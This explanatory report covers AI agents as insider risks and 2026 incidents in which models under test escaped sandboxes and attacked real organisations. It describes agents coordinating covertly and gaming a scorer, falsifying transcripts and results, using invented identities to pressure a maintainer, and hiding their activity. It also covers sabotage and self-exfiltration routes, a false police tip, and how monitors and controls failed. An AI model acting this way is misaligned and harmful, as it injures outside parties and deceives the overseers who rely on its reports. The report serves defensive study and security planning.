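Permissions and approval don't help when the attacker only wants to change what the agent tells its user. A hidden instruction that turns a bad review into a good one, or leaves a warning out of a summary, may involve no action for software to block. Organisations that deploy AI are responsible for this part of the problem, which some researchers think the field has neglected. The NCSC, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, advises them that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

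## AI systems as insiders and how to secure against them

A coding agent at a frontier developer may be able to read the company's source code, use its passwords and start jobs on its computing clusters, and it could misuse any of this access without an outside attacker. Banks and intelligence services have long dealt with people who have similar access, and some researchers have tried to apply what those organisations know to AI.

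In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Paul Martin, a former head of the British government's protective security agency, and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They suggest replacing "person" with "entity" to cover AI. Apollo Research, a group that studies misaligned behaviour in AI models, applied the idea to the US government in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026). The paper reduces insider risk to two elements: authorised access and an action that does damage, intentionally or not.

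### What an AI insider could do

| Harm | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Tampering with a task, a piece of research or a system | An agent weakens a safety test so that a later model passes it |
| Leak | Deliberately giving protected information to someone not entitled to it | An agent sends internal records to a journalist |
| Spill | Disclosing such information by accident | An agent pastes a password into a public bug report |
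| Self-exfiltration | A model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems | An agent uploads the weights to a rented server |
| Rogue internal deployment | A model running on the developer's own computers without permission or supervision | An agent starts another copy of itself under an innocent job name |
| Covert privilege escalation | Secretly gaining access to something off limits | An agent uses an administrator's key that it found in a file |

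Privilege escalation may do no damage by itself, but it lets an agent do more damage by the other routes. Sabotage is probably the hardest to notice, because it can look like ordinary work. Copying weights out creates network traffic that defenders can look for, but people may believe the result of a badly designed experiment for months.

Much of Anthropic's February 2026 report on sabotage risk concerns this slower kind of harm. The possible routes it lists include poisoning the training data of future models, leaving backdoors in code that would help those models, and "sandbagging" on safety research, or deliberately doing it less well than the model could. Anthropic uses "sabotage" more narrowly than the table does. Its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) limits sabotage risk to a model's autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, which excludes flattering a user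 or rigging code to pass its tests.

Most evidence that models would do these things comes from artificial tests. Pistillo and colleagues cite blackmail, sabotage and attempted self-exfiltration in research settings, and caution that models may behave differently once deployed. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

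### Security from outsiders and security from insiders

Shlegeris's distinction between security from outsiders and security from insiders helps explain why agents are awkward to secure. Facebook has to assume that some of its users are hostile, so nothing a user types into a new post should let them read a stranger's private messages. Facebook's software enforces this without an employee reviewing each post, which is possible because users need only a few fixed abilities and necessary because there are so many users. Shlegeris sometimes calls a system "manifestly safe" if it is designed to stay safe no matter what a user enters.

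Facebook can't treat its engineers this way, because some of them need direct access to machines that hold users' data, and their code will run on those machines. The company therefore relies on engineers to check each other. A second engineer reviews code before it goes live, and the most sensitive commands need more than one person's consent. This takes a lot of human labour, but there are far fewer engineers than users. An engineer caught testing the defences may also be fired or arrested, which leaves few chances to try again.

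Companies combine the two approaches. Security staff investigate unusual traffic to try to catch outsiders, and engineers get pre-approved commands so they seldom need unrestricted access.

Shlegeris thinks AIs working as engineers and researchers will probably need the same broad access that humans in those jobs have. In Shlegeris's experience, security staff at AI companies often imagine giving agents a small, carefully locked-down set of tools instead.

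An AI agent doesn't need access to the machines that run its own model, so a company can block access to them and treat any contact as an alarm. The company can also let an agent write code in a test environment and propose changes, but not deploy them. Someone must then judge whether the code is safe, because a fixed rule can control where an agent writes but can't reliably detect a subtle backdoor in a 300-line change. This is why agents that do engineering work should be treated more like insiders.

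Agents may also be as numerous as outsiders. If 1,000 agents each propose 20 changes a day and a proper review takes ten minutes, the reviews would take more than 3,300 hours a day, the full working time of over 400 people. A company in that position will want to have software do most of the reviewing, as Anthropic already does for changes to its infrastructure code. It then has to ask whether the reviewing software is more trustworthy than the agent that wrote the code.

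### How an agent differs from a disloyal employee

| | Human employee | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Money, grievance, ideology or pressure from a foreign state | A goal acquired in training, a badly specified task or an outsider's manipulation |
| Vetting | Identity, criminal record, work history, finances | Tests, the developer's documentation, the source of the training data |
| Deterrence | Dismissal, prosecution, disgrace | No established equivalent |
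| Speed | Slow enough for colleagues to notice and step in | Often faster than a person can follow |
| Copies | Each person is different | Thousands may share the same weights and the same flaw |
| Recording | Most conversations leave no record | The operator can record every input, output and use of a tool |

AI agents are in some ways easier to vet than people, because an employer can put a model through the same temptation 10,000 times, which it can't do with a job applicant. Martin and Mercer compare the document a developer publishes about a model to a CV, and suggest that a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could keep something like a criminal record for AI systems.

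A model may behave well only while somebody is testing it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines an "agentic insider threat" as an agent that behaves correctly under evaluation and misbehaves only in deployment, and concludes that no test before deployment can detect one. That conclusion follows from the definition, and it leaves open how many such models exist and how often tests would miss a model that hides its misbehavior less well.

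Passing a test is also weak evidence of how a model will behave after later changes. Most known human insiders became threats after they joined. A model may already have a dangerous tendency when it arrives, or its behaviour may change because well-meaning developers keep editing its instructions, a problem Martin and Mercer call "prompt-rot". When a company upgrades its model, it replaces every agent at once, so the new version needs as much scrutiny as the old one had.

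The comparison with employees works worst for deterrence. Martin and Mercer propose persuading outside attackers that any attempt to plant or manipulate an AI insider will fail and become public. That might deter a foreign intelligence service, but it does nothing about an agent that causes harm without being manipulated. A company can withdraw a model, as it can dismiss an employee, but there is no good reason to assume that the threat of withdrawal will restrain the model.

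The two-person rule is weaker when both parties are copies of the same model. Asking a second engineer to approve a command helps because that engineer probably has different interests and makes different mistakes, but a second copy of a model may approve exactly what the first got wrong. Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different vendors to check each other, which should help, although models trained on much the same text could still share some flaws. One advantage of shared weights for the defender is that a successful fix to the model reaches every copy.

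In RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, Martin and Mercer argue that AI insiders will be harder to detect than human ones, because AI can take in more information and is better at spotting patterns in it, and so will be better at learning to avoid detection. They may be right about very capable models, but they give too little weight to how much the operator can see. The operator of an AI agent can store everything the agent reads and writes, whereas an employer can't read everything an employee reads and writes at work and at home. Interpreting the record is harder, because a model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its answer. Martin and Mercer point out that people's explanations of their own decisions have the same weakness.

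Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. An AI agent can do the same damage as a person, such as deleting a database, but preventing it calls for a different mix of measures. Those that limit what an insider can do carry over to agents fairly well, while those that work on a person's loyalties mostly don't. Martin and Mercer speculate that telling a model it is a happy, loyal employee might make it more trustworthy, but they offer no evidence for this. They also concede that many established personnel security practices have little evidence behind them even for people.

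Most US rules on insider threats refer to "a person" or "personnel", so Pistillo and colleagues warn that existing programmes may not cover an AI model with access to the same secrets. They want the government to test models in the settings where they will work, monitor them continuously, and decide in advance which behaviour should lead to a model losing its access.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

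In May 2026, six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States (CISA and the NSA) jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It recommends protecting agents within an organisation's existing security framework and using them only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. The US military has been less cautious. Pistillo and colleagues report that it has put AI models on classified networks and authorised agents to work with its most sensitive unclassified data. Organisations that take such risks have a greater need to follow the rest of the advice.

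The agencies want each agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and they want a register of which agents exist and what they may do. People often find it easier to let an agent use their own login, but in Okta's *AI agents are the new insider threat*, the head of security at the grocery delivery company Instacart counts this among the most dangerous habits. The agent's actions are then recorded as the employee's, and nobody can cut off the agent without also cutting off the employee. A register also lets services refuse any program not on it, which would hamper a rogue copy.

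Giving each agent a separate identity takes administrative work, because agents can start other agents to handle parts of a task and the register soon goes out of date. Standards are also unfinished. In February, NIST (2026) was still asking organisations what new problems agents bring and how to identify, authorise and audit them. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counted more than 600 formal responses to the NIST paper.

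A short-lived credential is a password or key that stops working when the job ends. An agent can't save the key and use it again next week, though it could still do harm during the job. Short-lived credentials also counter "privilege creep", in which employees keep their old access when they change roles. But a three-week training run can't depend on a key that expires after an hour unless another service renews it. The work stops if that service fails, and an attacker who controls the service can issue new keys.

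Least privilege limits the harm that an agent can do while its credentials still work. The agencies describe an agent that installs security updates and has permission to write almost anywhere on the company's devices. An employee outside the IT team asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. If the agent had been able to write only to the folders that updates need, it could not have deleted them, whether or not the employee meant harm.

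However, someone has to work out which permissions each task requires, and research tasks are hard to predict. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent will keep stopping to ask for more or may look for another way to finish. Anthropic tells external testers of its models to check first that each task is solvable, because agents given an impossible task often try approaches nobody intended. A company that tightens an agent's permissions should therefore also tell it to stop and report when it gets stuck.

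A default-deny rule for outbound traffic blocks every connection except those on an approved list. It makes it much harder for an agent to send secrets to an unknown address or end up on an unfamiliar website, and it complements the limits on outgoing data that protect weights. The rule quickly gets in programmers' way, since their ordinary work involves downloading software and looking things up. Each exception also weakens it. If the list includes a public site for sharing code, an agent can upload the company's secrets there as easily as it can download a library.

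Isolation keeps a failure in one place from spreading. Anthropic asks its outside testers to run cybersecurity tests in a sandbox with no internet access, connected only to the service that runs the model, and to keep the keys for that service outside the sandbox. They should check the configuration before every test. They should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. These precautions take time, and any sandbox makes an agent less useful.

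Anthropic also recommends telling the model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If someone has left a connection open by mistake, the second sentence is false, and a model relying on it may treat the real websites it finds as part of the exercise. The first sentence is still a clear instruction in that case.

### Records, approvals and stopping a run

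An agent that can edit its own records can hide what it did. The agencies therefore recommend isolating agents where they can't write to the logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log. A separate program can record each action as it passes from the agent to a tool. This log helps investigators find the cause and reverse the damage, but it doesn't prevent the action.

These logs get very large because agents produce long chains of reasoning and repeatedly copy the same material. The agencies warn that useful signals are hard to pick out. A full record may also contain every password and customer file the agent handled, so the company has to guard the log as carefully as the original data.

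For decisions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree, and for high-stakes decisions they suggest also requiring human approval. These checks can stop a single bad decision from deleting critical records or resetting a system. The agencies also insist that the system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval, since an agent that makes that choice can skip the check by labeling an action as routine. Approval takes time, and Instacart's head of security describes users who eventually tell the agent to stop asking and just do what is helpful.

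Being able to stop a run matters most when an agent works faster than people can review its actions. During its high-risk tests, Anthropic uses a classifier that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious. If the classifier detects an attempt to escape, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Besides stopping the model's next reply, the operator may have to cancel the model's credentials, halt any agents it has started and shut down programs it left running.

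False alarms are one drawback of this. An interrupted job can also leave a system half changed, so operators need a way to return to the last working version. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised in July that people should be able to review an agent's actions and reverse them where necessary. People can reverse a code change but not a sent email, so actions that nobody can undo need approval beforehand.

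Few organisations have the resources to apply all of these measures everywhere. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in 2026, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. A smaller company would do better to keep its agents away from anything valuable until it has the staff to supervise them.

### Whether "insider threat" is the right name

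Much of the harmful behaviour developers have reported looks more like overeagerness than betrayal. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview, which its staff used heavily, had no dangerous coherent goals, but said it had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete tasks. Its preliminary explanation for that summer's incidents was "motivated reasoning", in which a model explains away signs that the systems it is attacking are real, and "recklessness". IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the cases Anthropic disclosed in October included models submitting forms they shouldn't have. A company that treats all of this as an insider threat might look for deliberate betrayal when it should be fixing its training.

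Training seems to be part of the cause. Developers reward models for completing practice tasks, and a task with a loophole rewards cheating. In spring 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the training environments in its main mix for loopholes, broken tasks or other faults. It also trained a model on 80 flawed environments as an experiment. In cybersecurity simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. Several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same simulations.

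The experiment supports the objection, since a drive for high scores was enough to cause the behaviour, without a grudge or payment from a foreign power. But "error" is too mild a word, because the model did not work around the monitor through carelessness. Anthropic has also published case studies in which a model acts on its own motivation against the user's instructions, for instance to protect another model.

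Pistillo and colleagues point out that the official US definition of insider threat already covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". Related guidance also includes carelessness and mistakes. The term is therefore technically correct for AI agents, but many people will associate it with treachery, and Martin and Mercer encourage this by writing about betrayed trust. "Insider risk" is a better term for agents because it doesn't imply a motive.

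The same restrictions work whatever an agent's motive, but the motive affects what a company can learn from its records. A careless agent usually leaves its mistakes visible, so the company can count them and check whether a fix has worked, but it may never detect a code change that an agent conceals. A company that bases its security budget on recorded incidents will therefore probably spend too little on logs that agents can't alter and on reviewers that don't share the agents' flaws.

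## Incidents in 2026 in which models exceeded their bounds

In 2026, models being tested by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked real organisations that had not agreed to take part. Nobody had told the models to attack these organisations. The three testers' published accounts make it possible to compare what the models did and how long people took to notice.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

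OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The test ran in a sandbox with no direct internet access, and the agents got past that isolation by exploiting flaws in software they could reach from inside. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published afterwards.

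| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| May 8 to 26 | Began leaving one another messages on a shared software service, then reached the internet | An internal team saw some of the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| June 26 and 27 | Took administrator control of the service and probed the network | An alert went off; on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
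| July 4 to 7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the break-in, rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again | OpenAI lists no response |
| July 11 to 13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on July 16 |
| July 19 | Broke into more of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert went off and OpenAI began stopping the tests |
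| July 20 and 21 | | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion, told Hugging Face and went public |

The alert of June 27 was probably OpenAI's best chance to prevent the intrusion. The staff who investigated it found that agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but advised that the run could continue. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the staff may have thought the test was working as intended. Stopping that run might not have been enough, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that began in July. But if the staff had treated the alert as a break-in, OpenAI would have had two weeks to look for other weaknesses instead of the six days it had after the service failed.

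OpenAI also used those six days badly. It fixed the flaws its staff had found and restarted cyber tests on July 7, but the agents were back on the internet a day later. The incident response leads still didn't understand that agents were working together through the messages. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack.

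The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to a computer cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but it never went live. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, and The Decoder put the total at roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, although agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, in its research systems on July 19.

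Two staff members from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. In a summary of the same title, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells.

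METR and OpenAI disagree somewhat about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for the solutions to the test. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had found a general way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they got by cheating. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers without attacking Hugging Face. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

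METR's evidence has limits. OpenAI chose the period METR could examine, could remove non-public information from METR's report, and excluded the quality of its own safeguards and response from the review. The account of the June 27 decision is therefore OpenAI's own. The transcripts were so long that METR had to rely on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, for much of the reading. METR took no payment, but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the work.

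### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that turned up three incidents, the earliest from April. The review had missed some runs, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

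All four happened during "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that there was no internet access, but the environment was misconfigured and allowed it. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had noticed.

Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. In four runs, it attacked that company, taking credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public library that most people use to install Python software. The code was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Mythos 5 then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

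An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real. In the fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied less, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic tried to contact the organisations involved in the first three incidents, and the two it reached hadn't noticed anything.

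Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of reruns, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to tell what they would do to a real company. However, Mythos 5 had stated the same thing while it was attacking a real company.

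### The AI Security Institute's incident

AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and deliberately left its internet connection open so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

Most of the 19 belonged to one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. One agent also left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

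This began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's record within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. In June, OpenAI's staff also understood roughly what was happening but did not stop the run, though they had far more agents to deal with. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

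### The false police tip

Anthropic disclosed more cases on October 9, and the best known did not involve hacking. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages on July 18. It came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and used the police's online form to report seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that Anthropic had forbidden the model to create accounts or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

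An Anthropic model sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. In other cases in the same disclosure, Claude models exploited flaws in outside servers and got around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee.

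Anthropic considers the behaviour in its four earlier incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out an attack. A false tip is much less serious than a break-in, but filling in web forms is ordinary use, so the case weakens that reassurance.

### What went wrong

| | OpenAI | Anthropic's four incidents | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Too weak to hold the agents | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
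| Usual safeguards | Off or reduced for the test | Off for the test | Off for the test |
| The task | Apparently impossible for many agents | Target out of reach in several runs | Some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed |
| Signs that targets were real | Agents knew the attack was outside their task | Models explained the signs away or carried on regardless | Unclear |

Testers switch off the usual safeguards to find out the most a model can do, so the incidents are a poor guide to what customers should expect. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents were over a hundred times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. Anthropic found that the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked its first three incidents. But developers will keep testing without these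 safeguards, so the test environment has to be safe without them.

Impossible tasks clearly contributed to the misbehavior. The 198 tasks that no model has ever solved make up 22 percent of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but 93 percent of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed in their messages. Agents were also more likely to join in the longer they were allowed to work. Difficulty can't be the only cause, though, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

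The incidents don't show how often models misbehave in general. Anthropic's first review found harmful conduct in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, whereas AISI found it in one in 12. The difference is probably due more to the tests than to the models. AISI gave very capable models an open connection and a hard problem, while Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have had internet access.

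### Operational failure or misalignment

On July 30, Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It had told the models they were in a simulation and asked them to attack something, and their attacks would have been harmless if the environment had been sealed. The most recent of the three models had stopped on its own, which Anthropic took as a hopeful sign. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise blames a misconfiguration rather than a model's decision to break out.

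Anthropic has since changed its mind and now says it relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its code would be wrong if the internet were real. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof that the situation was staged.

Anthropic tested whether this belief was driving the model's behaviour by restarting it from points within the transcript and changing the evidence it saw. When the evidence that the systems were real was clearer, Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but mostly kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The research model that stopped by itself may have done so by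 chance, since it kept attacking in most reruns. Opus 4.7 behaved somewhat better. It knew that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added hints that it did not.

The evidence of misalignment is stronger for OpenAI's agents, which had to break out and, according to METR, recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned but describes the circumstances as rare. OpenAI's training had rewarded similar conduct. In one exercise, an agent asked to recreate a program found a way to copy the hidden original and got full marks. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that probing of forbidden systems had increased as training went on.

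"Operational failure" is a fair description of how outsiders came to be harmed, since an open connection let an attack reach a real company. But it describes the models' conduct poorly, because an open connection doesn't explain why a model invented people to deceive a volunteer or ignored signs that its target was real. METR had agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff, and AISI was arranging a similar review. Those reviews could test the second explanation, which still comes from Anthropic, the company that trained the models.

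Misalignment of this kind falls far short of a lasting plan to escape human control. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents, however, coordinated and tried to falsify their own transcripts. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained faked results, all small and easy to spot. The fakes were aimed at the automatic scorer, and METR rarely found an agent that seemed to be trying to deceive people.

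The agents' work outlasted individual runs. On July 19, a different OpenAI model found stolen key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. This did not require a long-term plan, because nobody had deleted the files and the later agent had a use for them. An investigator who looked at each run separately could miss the connection.

### The repairs

| Layer | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
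|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Stronger sandboxes behind two independent network barriers | Stronger sandboxes; no live internet in internal tests since October | Narrower internet access, which staff must justify |
| Monitoring | Software that reads agents' reasoning and actions | Software that blocks an escape attempt before it happens | Live monitoring that can flag or block actions |
| Response | A pause unless staff can quickly show that an alert is false | Automatic end to the task and an alert to a person | Covered by the live monitoring |
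| Task design | ExploitGym withdrawn | Clear limits in prompts; a check that each task is solvable | A check that the intended solution works |
| Training | Penalties for unsafe behaviour and rules for when to intervene | Removal of tasks that reward cheating; more alignment training | None, since it tests other organisations' models |

OpenAI also shut down the research model and locked away its weights. Its new rule for alerts addresses the failure on June 27, when staff could let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Staff now have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. The second network barrier addresses the mistake of early July, when OpenAI closed the flaws it knew about and the agents found another within a day.

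OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It designed that monitoring after studying the incident, so this is weaker evidence that the monitoring works than catching a new incident would be. The agents were also unusually easy to catch this way, because they wrote openly in their reasoning about tricking the scorer.

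A similar monitor failed when Anthropic tried it on the Mythos 5 incident. It accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated, and so found no real harm. Anthropic's live blocking software, however, reliably caught the behaviour. A developer that relies on reading a model's reasoning could therefore miss cases in which that reasoning has led the model to a false conclusion, unless another monitor judges the model's actions separately.

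## What AI adds to the power of attackers

The models in those incidents attacked outsiders without anyone telling them to, but a criminal or an intelligence service can also instruct a model to attack. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI probably won't change what hostile groups want, but it is highly likely to help them work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale.

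### Where AI saves skill, time and money

An attack usually has five broad stages: researching the target, finding a flaw, gaining entry, moving through the network and causing harm, for instance by stealing data. AI helps with some stages more than others.

Researching a target takes more patience than skill, so AI mainly saves attackers time. The NCSC warns that attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years (Alexander Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

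Finding an unknown flaw has traditionally taken rare skill. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found such flaws in a widely used database system, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The attacker then has to turn the flaw into a working attack, which is difficult even for security researchers. In the *ExploitGym* tests (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded, it took about 50 minutes and $23 of computing on average.

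There is less evidence on gaining entry, because many tests start with the attacker already inside. Attackers may not need much help at this stage. Most of the models that reached real systems during tests in the summer of 2026 got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

Models are now very good at moving through a simulated network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time in Irregular's tests of this, compared with 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it was hardly better than Sol at evading detection, succeeding 52 percent of the time compared with 51. Evading detection is the skill a spy needs most to stay in a network for months. Tests also tend to end once the model has taken control, so they show little about how much AI helps with the harm that follows.

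### AISI's tasks and ranges

AISI has measured models' hacking ability since 2023. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10 percent of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half in 2025.

AISI also compares models with people. It has a set of self-contained hacking tasks and timed human experts on more than a third of them. For the rest, it relies on experts' estimates. It then works out how long a task a model can complete 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could manage tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

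In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026, it estimated that the length was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI couldn't tell whether they had started a new, faster one.

These tasks have become too easy to measure the best models. The longest takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare results over the years. Without this limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time.

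To test models on longer attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to work through on its own. AISI allowed models up to 100 million tokens on its first two ranges and thought that a larger budget would probably have improved the results, especially for recent models. The latest results are in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The table also includes a figure from OpenAI for GPT-5.6 Sol on the oldest range.

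| Range | Design | Runs in which the model succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32 steps through a small, weakly defended company network | GPT-5.5: 3 of 10; Mythos Preview: 6 of 10; GPT-5.6 Sol: 7 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A second network without active defences | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A company network with stronger security and no planted way in | GPT-5.6 Sol: none; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

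Both Astra models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, though AISI had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older model, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429.

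The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI had spent five months building the range, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. Some news coverage contrasted the two times, but the contrast doesn't show how long a human attacker would take.

### How a range differs from a defended network

Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no team to notice an intruder and respond, so the test can't show whether either model could have stayed hidden or kept its access. Irregular's results on evasion suggest that a good security team would have had a fair chance of catching the models.

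The models also had a head start, because a mistake in the setup gave them more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials. AISI compares this to starting from a foothold an attacker has already gained. The next version will test separately whether models can break in from outside and what they can do once inside.

Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. An attacker therefore has less to search, but also fewer careless people and forgotten accounts to exploit. AISI also switched off the models' usual safeguards. Thesis9 reports that AISI still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than the range required.

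The missing security team matters less for a small firm that has nobody watching its network at night. Such a firm probably also has weaker protections than Zero Energy, which follows many practices that experts recommend.

### ExploitGym and tests on real software

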